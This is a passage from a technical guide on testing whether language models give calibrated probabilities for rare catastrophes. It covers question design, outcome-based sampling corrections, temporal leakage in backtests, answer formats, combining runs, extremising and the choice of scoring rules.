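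An evaluator could ask a language model for the probability that each US reactor will have a precursor next year. The US fleet has about seven precursors a year, so outcomes would accumulate much faster than for core damage. However, the probability that a precursor leads to core damage comes from the NRC's risk model, and counting precursors does not test that model. A forecaster could predict precursors perfectly and still be wrong about how often they lead to core damage.

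The programme also depends on compulsory reporting. Resident inspectors would notice a missing report and the penalties are severe, so Sattison calls compliance "virtually absolute". Where reporting is voluntary, a rise in reported near misses may only mean that more people are reporting them.

### The steps of a causal chain

The probability of a catastrophe that needs three things to go wrong is

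P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

In an invented example, a reactor has a 5% chance of losing outside power in a year. If it does, there is a 2% chance that all its backup generators fail, and if they fail, there is a 10% chance that the operators do not restore cooling in time. The chance of an accident through all three steps is therefore 0.01% a year. Over 1,000 reactor-years, an evaluator would expect 50 losses of power, one failure of all the generators, and 0.1 accidents. The first step is easy to test, but the later ones are almost as hard to test as the original question.

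Separate tests of the later steps can help. Engineers regularly start backup generators to check that they work, and the NRC's early analyses used both these tests and real emergencies to estimate failure rates. Separate estimates can mislead if one cause affects several steps, as when a hurricane cuts the power and floods the generators. Errors also multiply across steps, so if a model overstates each of the three probabilities twofold, its answer for the whole chain is eight times too high.

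### Early questions about a distant event

There is no agreed chain of this kind for a catastrophe caused by AI. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for early signs by interviewing 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters. Their distant question was whether AI would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people before 2100. They asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely and would greatly change that person's answer, and turned the suggestions into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was, and how likely extinction would be if it did or did not happen.

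The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the question's answer to change their forecast. Suppose a forecaster gives extinction a 1% probability, and would raise this to 3% after an event that is 20% likely. To be consistent, they must lower it to 0.5% if the event does not happen, since 0.2 × 3% + 0.8 × 0.5% = 1%. The average change is 0.8 percentage points. If an event would raise the forecast to 50% but has only a 0.1% probability, the average change is only about 0.1 points, because the event will almost certainly not happen.

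On a standardized version of this measure, interview questions that resolve by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms (p = 0.025). The most informative interview question overall was about large-scale deaths caused by AI, followed by an ineffectual response. It scored 6.34% of the maximum, compared with 0.28% for the highest-scoring platform question.

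This is a good way to choose questions, but it is expensive, and eight forecasters is a small group. The scores also describe how the forecasters expected to change their minds, which may differ from how they should. The outcome of an early question tests only the probability of the early event. If a model correctly gives an AI disaster by 2030 a 5% chance, that doesn't confirm its estimate of how much such a disaster would raise the risk of extinction.

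### Write the questions before the outcomes exist

It is safest to choose questions by a rule that someone else could apply to get the same list. The rule could be to include every country in every month of 2027, or a random sample of those country-months. An evaluator who picks questions one at a time will tend to choose countries already in the news. Quiet countries belong in the set too, because they test the lowest probabilities. King and Zeng mention Burkina Faso and St Lucia, two countries with hardly any relationship that could lead to war. Some researchers reasonably drop such pairs and study only "politically relevant" ones, but their results then apply only to the pairs they kept.

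An evaluator with a limited budget may still include a larger share of high-risk countries, provided the selection rule uses only information available in advance. A calibrated model should be calibrated in those countries too. If the evaluator wants an average for the whole grid, weights can correct for the larger share. Selecting cases after the outcomes are known can bias the score. For instance, scoring only the events that happened rewards a model for exaggerating every risk.

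The resolution criteria should leave little room for dispute. One *Conditional Trees* question concerns AI systems that take away people's rights, and it would resolve Yes if, for example, they froze assets affecting at least 1% of a country's population for over a year. The evaluator should also name the data source and the version that counts. For example, two of the ten nuclear precursors for 2024 were still preliminary when the annual report appeared. Publication dates matter too, since the NRC released its *Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2025 Annual Report* (2026) on 16 June 2026, almost six months after 2025 ended.

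Mistakes in recording outcomes do far more damage when events are rare. Paleka and colleagues cite an error rate of 1–5% for a system that resolved questions automatically with web searches. With 1,000 questions and a true event rate of 0.1%, a 1% error rate would produce about ten false events for each real one, but ten or so recorded events are few enough to check by hand. Uncorrected errors also penalize accurate small probabilities. In a simplified case with 1% of outcomes recorded wrongly, Paleka and colleagues' formula shows that a forecaster gets a better logarithmic score by never giving a probability below about 2%, even when the true probability is lower.

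Before the first outcome arrives, the evaluator should publish a dated record of the questions, the model version, the prompt, the planned groups and the result that would count against the model. It also helps to plan several separate periods because, as Paleka and colleagues point out, one shock such as COVID-19 can affect nearly every question in a period, and a forecaster can top a ranking by betting everything on one shared outcome. For catastrophes, the obvious bet is that nothing will happen, so a model that gives every event a probability near zero will rank first in most years without a catastrophe.

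### Adding known events to the sample

For past events, the evaluator can collect outcomes with much less work by taking all the events and only some of the non-events. For example, they could take King and Zeng's 1,042 wars and a random 3,126 of the peaceful entries, three for each war, which requires 4,168 questions instead of 303,814. But wars then make up 25% of the sample instead of 0.34%, so a perfectly calibrated model would seem to understate the risk of war more than seventyfold.

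King and Zeng give a correction for logistic regression, which predicts the logarithm of the odds of an event from an intercept and a set of explanatory variables. (The odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not.) Let τ be the share of events in the full population and s their share in the sample. Sampling on the outcome changes only the intercept, so the evaluator subtracts

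ln[ (1 − τ)/τ × s/(1 − s) ]

Here the correction is ln(290.6 × 1/3) = ln 96.9 = 4.57. Because the sample contains every war but only one in 96.9 of the peaceful entries, the odds of war are 96.9 times too high for every kind of country pair. Subtracting 4.57 from the intercept divides the odds by 96.9.

| Probability in the sample | Odds in the sample | Corrected odds | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|---|
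| 5% | 0.053 | 0.00054 | 0.054% |
| 25% | 0.333 | 0.0034 | 0.34% |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.0155 | 1.5% |

The evaluator has to correct the outcome frequencies in the sample, but not the language model's stated probabilities, which already refer to the real world. One way is to fit a logistic regression to the sampled outcomes, with the log-odds of the stated probabilities as the only explanatory variable, and then correct the intercept for the sampling. If the language model is calibrated, the slope will be close to 1 and the corrected intercept close to 0.

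The evaluator can instead weight each war by τ/s, or 0.0137, and each peaceful entry by (1 − τ)/(1 − s), or 1.33. Weighting is more robust if the logistic form is wrong, but King and Zeng warn that the usual standard errors are severely biased with weighting.

Both methods require a known τ. The sample must also contain all the events or a random selection of them, and a random selection of non-events from the same population. King and Zeng give the example of a study comparing liver cancer patients at a local hospital with a random sample of Americans who do not have the disease. The patients differ from the others both in having cancer and in having sought medical care, and no change to the intercept can remove that second difference. Comparing well-known wars with random pairs of countries at peace has the same problem. Well-known wars may be the ones with the clearest warning signs, which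 would make a model's discrimination look better than it is.

The method also does not create more events, and their number still limits what the sample can show, as Allison stresses in *Logistic Regression for Rare Events* (2012). Estimates based on very few events also tend to be too low. In a simple example from King and Zeng, having only five events among 1,000 cases lowers the estimated odds by about 10%. When collecting non-events takes time or money, King and Zeng see little benefit in having more than two to five for each event.

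### What spoils tests on past events

Sampling on the outcome works only when the evaluator knows the outcomes, and by then the language model may have access to them too. Researchers often test models by asking them to forecast past events as if from an earlier date. Paleka and colleagues describe several ways answers leak to the model in these tests.

Sometimes the fact that a question has resolved reveals its answer. If a test in 2024 includes the resolved question "Will Sudan experience a civil war before 2036?", the answer must be Yes, since nobody could confirm a No until 2036. At least 3.8% of the questions in a dataset from Halawi and colleagues had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% in one from Tao and colleagues were trivial for similar reasons. Where the base rate is 1%, such questions could supply most of the events. The remedy is to include only questions for which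 every possible answer could be confirmed by the test date.

Web searches are a larger problem. Search engines let users exclude pages published after a certain date, but pages change and their dates may be wrong. *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval* (El Lahib, Xia and colleagues, 2026) checked the date-filtered results for about 390 resolved Metaculus questions. On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with major information from after the cutoff, and 41% had a page that revealed the answer. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%. The paper also tested a language model on 93 of the questions whose answers had leaked. Its average Brier score was 0.108 with documents that contained major leaks and 0.242 with clean documents, which is about what it would get by always saying 50%.

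Leakage was more common for older questions. For cutoffs in 2021 and 2022, more than 46% of the pages contained later information, compared with about 27% for 2025. This is a problem for anyone who goes back decades to find enough disasters. A page can also reveal an outcome by not mentioning an event. One search returned a timeline of US–Iran conflict running to 2025, which showed that there had been no war by 2024. Most questions about rare events resolve No, so a later page that doesn't mention a catastrophe may be enough to give a model the answer. Search rankings can also reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a cutoff before December 2018, the results gave prominence to the city's Institute of Virology.

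Even with search turned off, the model may remember outcomes from its training data. Developers publish training cutoffs as guidance for users, but Paleka and colleagues caution that these are not guarantees. When a prompt told a version of GPT-4o that its cutoff was later than the stated October 2023, the model gave the date of a meeting between Biden and Xi in mid-November 2023, although it may have guessed from earlier reports. It is safer to use only questions that resolved after the model's release date.

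Comparing a model's scores before and after its training cutoff does not show whether it used its memory. In *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting*, Zhang and Stadie (2026) tested five leading models only on questions that resolved after their cutoffs. Four still did significantly better on the earlier questions, because a model legitimately knows more about the months just after its training ends. A better check looks for a sudden jump in performance at the cutoff, relative to a model without that cutoff. This check found a jump for GPT-5.5, but it used only 60 questions from before the cutoff, which would include about one event at a base rate of 2%.

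Questions written from old news have a different bias, because news covers what happened. One generated set includes a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit in early November 2024. Nobody would have asked that beforehand, so the answer is almost certainly Yes. Paleka and colleagues judge that over 90% of the questions in that set are too specific to have been asked in advance. They also trained a small 2021 language model on such questions, without giving it any news. It answered more than 80% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 55% for questions from Metaculus and 59% for those from Manifold, another forecasting platform. The bias is especially harmful for rare events, because it leaves out most of the months when the event didn't happen.

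### Why famous disasters leak most

Zhang and Stadie describe memory as a pull on the forecast. If w is the strength of the pull, from 0 to 1, then

leaked forecast = (1 − w) × honest forecast + w × outcome

improvement in Brier score = (honest forecast − outcome)² × w(2 − w)

With w = 0.5, the second factor is 0.75, so a model that half remembers an outcome gets three quarters of the benefit of remembering it fully. The first factor is large only when the outcome was a surprise. Both factors are large for a famous disaster, because it was a surprise and thousands of documents describe it.

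Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 20 of which ended in disaster. Without any memory of the outcomes, a model forecasts 0.5% for every question, a quarter of the true rate. These forecasts imply five disasters, and if they were right, 20 or more would occur in fewer than one in a million tests. Now suppose the model has partly memorized the 20 disasters and no other outcomes, so it forecasts about 50% for each of them. The expected total rises to about 15, and the chance of 20 or more is about 8%. The model then passes a one-sided test at the 5% level and its average Brier score falls by 75%, even though its forecasts without memorization are still a quarter of the true rate.

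The example assumes that recall is as strong for surprising outcomes as for others. Zhang and Stadie tested this by training two copies of a model on the same text, except that one copy's documents stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. With 64 documents per question, leakage improved the Brier score by 0.010 on the easiest fifth of the questions and by 0.128 on the hardest fifth. This thirteenfold difference is smaller than the formula predicts because the pull was weaker for the most surprising outcomes. Real disasters appear in far more than 64 documents, so the pull may be stronger for them.

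A few extreme periods can strongly affect results from economic data. *Reading or Remembering?* (2026) found that the larger modern open models have memorized past outcomes and can retrieve them from a date alone. In its forecasting comparison, however, the swings of 2020 and 2021 affected the average error more than all the other quarters together, and the models' apparent advantage changed sign depending on which of the two years the researchers left out. The sample was therefore too small to show whether the models had used what they had memorized. An audit of this kind should report the smallest effect it could have detected.

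### Live questions and models with old training data

Live questions avoid these problems because nobody knows the answer when the model gives its forecast. However, the evaluator has to wait for the outcomes and can't pick out the events in advance. A grid with short periods reduces the wait. If the evaluator saves each forecast with its date, along with copies of the pages the model read, later researchers can reuse the test. But a newer model may have learned the outcomes in training, and giving it only the saved pages doesn't fix that.

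The alternative is to test a model that has never seen the outcomes. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) surveys several model families trained only on text from before a given date. ChronoGPT has a version for each year from 1999 to 2024, and Ranke-4B has cutoffs between 1913 and 1946. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) points out that an instruction-following model with no training data from after 1999 can be tested on more than two decades of history. That period includes a financial crisis and a pandemic.

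These models are small, however. TypewriterLM, trained on English from before 1913, has about 7 billion parameters, and *DatedGPT* (2026) compares its models with others that mostly have 1 to 2 billion. Their calibration is therefore weak evidence about GPT-6 Astra's. Keeping later text out of the training data is also difficult. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) mentions a model with a 1930 cutoff that had still learned about the president in office in 1936. Dated models are more useful for trying out a testing method, or for estimating how much memory helps a modern model of similar size. A current frontier model still has to be judged mainly on live questions.

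## Ask for small probabilities in a form that can express them

Even a good question set gives misleading results if the answer format doesn't allow very small probabilities. Suppose a model correctly estimates that each of 1,000 independent events has a 0.2% chance of happening, so about two of them will happen. If an evaluator asks for whole percentages, the model has to answer 0% or 1%, and it would probably fail a calibration test either way. If it answers 1% for every event, its forecasts imply ten events. The evaluator would reject them at the 5% level if four or fewer happened, and the chance of that is 95% when the true rate is 0.2%. If it answers 0%, a single event would prove the forecasts wrong, and the chance of at least one is 86%.

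Whole percentages can also hide errors. Estimates of 0.01% and 0.4% both round to 0%, so a fortyfold disagreement between two models disappears.

### Rounding and answers of zero

Coarse scales reduce accuracy even for ordinary probabilities. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) tested models on problems whose correct answers follow from Bayes' rule. With coarser scales, the models' answers matched numbers in the prompt less often but were further from the correct answers.

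Allowing decimals makes small answers possible, but a model may still round. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) explains that people often use round numbers, such as multiples of five, when they don't know the exact value. A model's answer of 1% may likewise mean only "small". Warning the model about this is unlikely to help. In *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities*, Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested 37 changes to a plain prompt on four models from 2024, using 100 questions. A warning about round numbers made the average Brier score 0.011 worse, and asking for the historical frequency first made it 0.011 better. Neither difference was significant after correction for the number of prompts. Only two prompts had a clear effect, and both made the score worse. The one that encouraged Bayesian reasoning worsened it by 0.030.

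An answer of exactly zero may mean "impossible" or "too small for this scale". The evaluator can ask again on a finer scale, but also needs a rule for any zeros that remain, such as replacing them with half the smallest step on the scale. If a model answers 0% to 1,000 questions, replacing each zero with 0.5% gives five expected events, while replacing it with 0.005% gives 0.05. An evaluator who picks the replacement after seeing the outcomes can therefore choose whether the model passes.

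### Odds, "1 in N" and familiar risks

Several formats can express AIRO's 0.01%, each with its own likely mistake.

| Format | How 0.01% looks | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage with decimals | 0.01% | Writing 0.01 to mean 1% |
| Odds | 1 to 9,999 | Reversing the two numbers |
| 1 in N | 1 in 10,000 | Giving a larger N for a larger risk |
| Power of ten | −4 | Being one unit out, a tenfold error |

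The format can also change the answer. In the 80,000 Hours podcast interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, the Forecasting Research Institute's research director describes a survey of several hundred members of the public. Their median probability of human extinction by 2100 was 5%, and their median for extinction caused by AI was 2%. The institute then gave the same people a list of rare events with known probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The medians fell to 1 in 15 million and 1 in 30 million, which are 750,000 and 600,000 times lower.

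The second survey changed both the format and the information, so it doesn't show which caused the fall. When the institute removed the least likely events from the list, several people chose the lowest probability still on it. Karger notes they may have been badly calibrated, or may only have wanted to say the risk was very low. Either way, their answers depended on the list, and an evaluator who gives a language model such a list risks the same problem.

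Researchers can compare question formats on events of known frequency, since nobody can check which survey came closer to the true risk of extinction. During the interview, Karger asked the host for the chance that an American dies of a bee or wasp sting. The host first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing that the figure for lightning was about 1 in 300,000, she changed her answer to 1 in 70,000, close to the true figure of about 1 in 50,000. This example covers only one person and one question, and a language model may have memorized the answer. An evaluator would need to run a pilot test with less familiar statistics before adding reference events to a prompt.

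A simple safeguard is to ask for the percentage and the "1 in N" form in the same answer. If a model writes "0.01%, or 1 in 100", the evaluator knows one of the numbers is wrong and can repeat the question. The evaluator can also ask separately for the probability that the event will not happen, a check that belongs with the tests of coherence.

### What "unlikely" means to a model

Models often describe risks in words, and readers may not attach the same numbers to those words. In *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026) gave 19 models eleven expressions, from "impossible" to "certain", and asked what whole number from 0 to 100 each one meant. They asked each model about each expression ten times for only a number and ten times for a number with a short explanation. They compared the answers with a human benchmark that combines 20 earlier studies.

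The models ranked the words as people do, but gave most of them higher numbers. "Possible" averaged about 51 for the models and 37 for people. The numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" added up to about 96 for the models and 85 for people, an average gap of about five points per word. The gap was only 2.1 points wider for negative words such as "unlikely" and "improbable" than for positive ones. The evidence for this difference was borderline (p = 0.05), and the difference was not significant when the models explained their answers. Explanations generally made each model more consistent, but did not remove the upward shift.

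A person who reads "unlikely" in a model's report will therefore tend to infer a lower probability than the model uses the word for. If the report is about the risk of a disaster, the reader will be too reassured.

Petridis and colleagues also gave each model a number, asked for a matching word, and then asked separately what number the word meant. GPT-5.5's final number differed from the original by an average of 4.5 points. Four small models had average errors above 25 points, the error they would get by always answering 50. GPT-5.4 returned only nine different numbers in 150 trials. Because the answers were whole numbers, the study can't show what the words mean below 1%, but ordinary English has few ways to distinguish 0.5% from 0.01%.

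People also communicate probabilities better with numbers than with words. Mandel and Irwin (2023) compared words, numbers and a combination of the two in an experiment with 1,202 participants. Numbers and the combination agreed better with a standard scale than words alone did, and with either one, participants separated low from high probabilities more clearly.

### More news, higher forecasts

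The material a model reads before answering can also inflate its forecasts. *The Corroboration Illusion* (Lu and Zhang, 2026) studied three forecasting systems built on open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The systems searched a news archive and answered 500 resolved questions from forecasting platforms, 15% of which had resolved Yes. The average forecast was 20% with no documents and 46% with three to five.

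Questions that attract more coverage may differ from the rest, so a fairer test adds articles to the same questions. Lu and Zhang had a language model write five articles for each question, each giving equal weight to developments pointing to Yes and to No. Adding these articles raised the average forecast by 2.9, 3.6 and 7.0 percentage points in the three systems. These averages cover all kinds of questions, so the effect on forecasts near zero could be smaller. But if an event has a true probability of 0.1%, even a one-point rise would turn an accurate forecast into 1.1%, eleven times the true probability.

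Lu and Zhang told one of the systems that most questions of this kind resolve No, and that coverage of a possibility is not evidence that it will happen. The system's average forecast was 39%, compared with 49% for the same model with an ordinary prompt. Its Brier score improved from 0.250 to 0.184, which is still worse than the 0.127 it would have scored by always answering 15%. The instruction may not account for the whole improvement, because the system also kept fewer articles. This is the same system whose forecasts moved by 7.0 points when it was given the five neutral articles.

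Such an instruction also gives the model information about the base rate. That information may be wrong for the test questions if the evaluator has added known events to the sample, as in King and Zeng's method.

Larger models may be more sceptical, as Lu and Zhang acknowledge, so these figures don't show that AIRO's forecasts are too high. An evaluator can repeat the neutral-article test on the model in question. The evaluator can also have the model make one forecast from each article and one without any article, then take the median. With the ordinary prompt, this improved the system's Brier score from 0.250 to 0.222.

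### Combining several answers

The same prompt can produce a different probability on each run, so evaluators often combine several answers, as Metaculus does with its bots. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a forecasting system from the investment firm Bridgewater that runs each question ten times. On 498 ForecastBench questions, combining the ten runs improved the Brier score from 0.1182 for a single run to 0.1140 with the mean and 0.1138 with the median.

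For rare events, the method of combining runs can strongly affect the result. Suppose five runs give 0.01%, 0.02%, 0.05%, 0.1% and 2%. The mean is 0.436% and the median is 0.05%. To find the geometric mean of odds, the evaluator converts each probability to odds, takes the fifth root of their product, and converts the result back to a probability, which gives 0.073%.

If the model gave the same five answers to each of 1,000 independent questions, the three rules would lead to these predictions:

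| Rule | Combined forecast | Events expected | Chance of no events | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.436% | 4.4 | 1.3% | 81% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.073% | 0.7 | 48% | 3.8% |
| Median | 0.05% | 0.5 | 61% | 1.4% |

If no events happen, the evaluator will reject the mean as too high and accept the other two. If three happen, the evaluator will accept the mean and reject the other two as too low, even though the model and its answers are the same.

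The right rule depends on why one run gave 2%. If the five answers represent five equally plausible views of the world, the mean is correct, because the probability of the event is the average over those views. The 2% answer accounts for 92% of that average, as it should, because most of the risk comes from the possibility that this view is right. If the 2% instead came from a misread question or a misplaced decimal point, the median is safer because one bad answer can't move it far. The geometric mean of odds lies between the mean and the median here, but a single answer of zero would reduce it to zero.

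Reading the reasoning behind the outlier can help. In the AIA Forecaster, a supervisor model looks for disagreements between the runs and searches for facts that would settle them. Its revised forecast replaces the mean only when the supervisor reports high confidence in the change. This method had a Brier score of 0.1125. A supervisor that read the runs but could not search scored 0.1168, worse than the simple mean. Alur and colleagues found that models given this task tend to overemphasize outliers.

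Asking for five estimates in one answer takes less compute than five separate runs but can't replace them, because the model generates each estimate with the earlier ones in context. Jhang asked GPT-6.1 Sol how likely it was that a keen hiker and birdwatcher drove a long-haul truck and belonged to a birdwatching club. The model gave 2% when asked for one number, and estimates from 0.5% to 5%, with a weighted mean of 1.925%, when asked for five with weights. In a separate experiment with Bayesian problems, requesting weights as well as estimates raised the average error by 2.75 percentage points.

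### Extremising

Alur and colleagues also found that language models hedge towards 50%, for example by answering 60% when the true probability is 85%. Extremising corrects for this by pushing forecasts away from 50%. The AIA Forecaster multiplies the logarithm of the odds by a fixed number d:

ln[corrected p / (1 − corrected p)] = d × ln[p / (1 − p)]

Alur and colleagues took d = √3 (about 1.73) from earlier work on combining forecasts. The correction lowered the Brier score on the 498 questions from 0.1140 to 0.1076. Most of the gain came from forecasts between 20% and 40% or between 60% and 80%. The correction changes small probabilities by a much larger proportion.

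| Original forecast | After extremising | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 33% | 1.2-fold |
| 30% | 19% | 1.6-fold |
| 10% | 2.2% | 4.6-fold |
| 0.5% | 0.010% | 48-fold |

Suppose a model gives 0.5% to each of 1,000 events and is perfectly calibrated. About five events will happen, but the corrected forecasts imply only 0.1. An evaluator would reject the corrected forecasts if two or more events happened, and the chance of that is 96%. Fitting d to the benchmark makes the error larger. The best value for the AIA Forecaster was 2.27, which would turn 0.5% into 0.0006%, a reduction of more than 800-fold.

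Some downward correction near zero may still be right. Alur and colleagues describe models that answer 95% when the outcome is certain, in case something unexpected happens. The same caution could turn a risk of 0.01% into a forecast of 1%. But the evaluator can't estimate the size of the correction from mid-range questions and has to use rare-event questions, usually by pooling several groups of them.

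### A protocol for eliciting forecasts

The record that the evaluator publishes in advance covers the prompt and the model version. Before the first forecast, it should also fix:

1. The answer format, any reference events and any statement about how often such questions resolve Yes.
2. The model's settings, its search tools and the number of pages it may read.
3. The number of runs per question, each in a new conversation.
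4. The rules for zeros, refusals and unreadable answers. Schoenegger and colleagues were missing 419 of about 15,200 planned forecasts. If a model refuses mainly questions about catastrophes, dropping them could remove most of the events.
5. The rule for combining the runs, and any later correction with the data used to fit it.

The evaluator should save every raw answer so that others can apply a different rule to the same runs. Each combination of these choices is a separate forecaster with its own calibration. Three answer formats, search on or off, and three ways of combining runs make 18 forecasters, and the best score among them will be partly due to luck. An evaluator who wants to choose between them should use one set of questions to pick the best and another to test it. A live system such as AIRO also becomes a different forecaster when a new model enters its group of four, so its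 earlier record applies only to the previous group.

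## Choose scores that register errors in small probabilities

The Brier and logarithmic scores both reward honest forecasts, but they penalize errors in probabilities near zero very differently.

Suppose an event has a true probability of 1%. The table shows the expected penalty for several forecasts, which is how much worse each one's expected score is than a 1% forecast's. The logarithmic penalties are in nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

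| Forecast | Brier penalty | Logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000100 | infinite |
| 0.01% | 0.000098 | 0.036 |
| 0.1% | 0.000081 | 0.014 |
| 2% | 0.000100 | 0.003 |
| 10% | 0.0081 | 0.071 |

If an event's true probability is 1%, forecasts of 0.1% and 10% are both wrong by a factor of ten. Compared with a correct forecast, the 10% forecast adds 100 times as much to the expected Brier penalty as the 0.1% forecast does, but only about five times as much to the expected logarithmic penalty. The Brier penalty depends on the gap in percentage points, so even a forecast of 0%, the lowest possible, is penalized no more on average than a forecast of 2%. An evaluator who worries that a model understates risks should therefore prefer the logarithmic score.

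However, changing the score doesn't add evidence. Suppose one model assigns a probability of 0.1% to the event in each of 300 questions, another assigns 1%, and the true rate is 1%. Both scores rank the 0.1% model first if at most one event happens, which has a 20% chance.

The Brier score is least informative when a test mixes rare events with uncertain ones. Paleka and colleagues give an example with 50 questions that are like coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% base rate. One forecaster predicts every rare event perfectly but says 50% on each coin-flip question, for an average Brier score of 0.125. Another knows only the base rate of the rare events but has some skill on the coin-flip questions, where it scores 0.15 instead of 0.25. It ranks first because its average is about 0.1, and lower Brier scores are better.

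The logarithmic score narrows this gap, but the second forecaster still scores better. If it gets its 0.15 from calibrated forecasts of 82% and 18%, the averages are 0.347 for the first forecaster and 0.338 for the second. If the base rate for the rare events were 1%, the averages would be 0.347 and 0.267. The evaluator should therefore report a separate score for the rare questions, using groups fixed before the outcomes are known.

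### Zeros and floors

If a model gives an event a probability of zero and the event happens, its average logarithmic score is infinite, however good its other forecasts are. If the forecast was 0.1%, the event adds 6.9 to the total logarithmic score, and if it was one in a million, the event adds 13.8. By comparison, the Brier score for a single forecast never exceeds 1.

Even a calibrated model's average score depends heavily on luck. If a model correctly gives 0.1% to each of 1,000 independent questions, its average logarithmic score is 0.001 if no event happens, 0.008 if one does and 0.015 if two do. No event and one event each have a 37% chance. The evaluator should report the number of events next to the score, and show how much of the score came from the event to which the model gave the lowest probability.

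Many evaluators avoid infinite scores by raising every forecast below a chosen floor to that floor. The penalty for a mistaken zero then depends on the floor. For example, one model might always answer zero and another always answer 0.1% on a set of 1,000 questions in which one event happens.

| Floor | Score of the model that answers zero | Score of the model that answers 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 0.0138 | 0.0079 |
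| 0.01% | 0.0093 | 0.0079 |
| 0.1% | 0.0079 | 0.0079 |

With a floor of 0.1%, a model that assigns every disaster a probability of zero ties with one that gives the exact observed frequency. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.001% gets the same score for reporting 0.05%. The score is still proper, because no other report has a better expected score than the honest one, but it no longer rewards honesty about probabilities below the floor.

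The floor should therefore be well below the smallest probability the test is meant to assess. If outcomes may have been recorded wrongly, checking the recorded events by hand is better than raising the floor. Tests that compare expected with observed counts should use the forecasts without the floor, because a floor inflates the expected count.

### Why expected calibration error misleads

Papers on forecasting often report expected calibration error. To compute it, the evaluator groups the forecasts and finds the gap between the average forecast and the observed frequency in each group. The error is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of questions in each group.

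For rare events, the gap between the forecast and the observed frequency mostly reflects luck. Suppose a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives 1% to each of 100 independent questions. The observed frequency can only be a whole percentage, and its average distance from 1% is 2 × 0.99^100, or 0.73 percentage points. A forecaster who says 0.1% for the same questions, understating the risk tenfold, has an average error of 0.97 points, which is only slightly worse. There is also a 37% chance that no event happens, in which case the error is 0.1 points for the forecaster who said 0.1% and 1 point for the calibrated one.

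Using more questions reduces the effect of chance, but calibration error is still measured in percentage points. If a model assigns 0.01% to events with a true probability of 0.1%, its calibration error approaches 0.09 percentage points as the number of questions grows, which would round to zero in a paper that reports whole points. The observed-to-expected ratio, the number of events that occur divided by the sum of the stated probabilities across all questions, would approach 10.

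A forecaster who knows very little can also have a low calibration error. Paleka and colleagues imagine a conclave of 100 cardinals. A forecaster who gives each of them a 1% chance of becoming pope has a calibration error of zero, because exactly one of the 100 wins. A better-informed forecaster gives 10% to each of five front-runners, including the eventual winner, and 0.5% to each of the others. This forecaster has a higher calibration error, 0.98 percentage points, but a better Brier score (0.0085 against 0.0099) and a much better logarithmic score (0.032 against 0.056).

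Benchmarks built from prediction markets contain many questions of this kind. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) tested language models on 1,367 events with 72,136 yes-or-no markets, about 53 per event. One example asks which team will win the NBA championship. A forecaster who knows nothing about basketball could give each of the 30 teams a 1 in 30 chance and be perfectly calibrated. The paper cites small calibration errors as a sign of forecasting ability, but it also reports Brier scores and market returns, on which a skilled forecaster would do better than this one.

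### Reliability diagrams with consistency bands

A reliability diagram shows more than a single number can. For each group of forecasts, it plots the average forecast on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. If the model is calibrated, the points should lie near the diagonal. A consistency band marks the range where each point would fall 95% of the time if the stated probabilities were right.

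To find the band, the evaluator simulates an outcome for every question using the model's own probability, records the frequency in each group, and repeats this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the simulated frequencies form the band. If outcomes are likely to be correlated, the simulation has to include the correlation, which usually widens the band. For independent questions, the bands might look like this:

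| Stated probability | Questions | Events expected | Events within the band | Frequencies within the band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 1 | 0 to 3 | 0% to 0.3% |
| 1% | 300 | 3 | 0 to 7 | 0% to 2.3% |
| 5% | 200 | 10 | 4 to 16 | 2% to 8% |
| 20% | 100 | 20 | 12 to 28 | 12% to 28% |

Four events in the 0.1% group would suggest that the model understates these risks. Zero events would be consistent with its forecasts, but also with a true probability of 0.01%. In the two lowest groups the band includes zero, so even seeing no events would not show that the model overstates the risks.

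An ordinary diagram with axes from 0% to 100% squeezes the two lowest groups into one corner. Groups ten percentage points wide are worse because they combine forecasts of 0.01% and 9%. Logarithmic axes and groups solve both problems, but a logarithmic axis can't show a frequency of zero. The evaluator can mark groups with no observed events along the bottom edge and print the expected and observed counts beside every point.

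### Skill scores and their reference forecast

Brier scores for rare events look impressively low whatever the model knows. If the base rate is b, a forecaster who always states it has an expected Brier score of b(1 − b), which is 0.25 for coin flips and 0.001 for events with a probability of 0.1%. A skill score corrects for this by comparing the model with a simple reference forecast:

Brier skill score = 1 − (model's average Brier score) / (reference's average Brier score)

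A perfect model scores 1, a model no better than the reference scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. The same formula works for the logarithmic score.

The result can depend as much on the reference as on the model. In the invented test with 1,000 banking questions and 20 crises, Ben's probabilities were calibrated and Carla's were three times too high. This table compares their forecasts with four possible base rates.

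| Reference forecast | Ben, Brier skill | Carla, Brier skill | Ben, logarithmic skill | Carla, logarithmic skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 6% | −21% | 23% | 4% |
| 2% | 5% | −22% | 13% | −9% |
| 5% | 9% | −17% | 23% | 3% |
| 10% | 28% | 8% | 43% | 29% |

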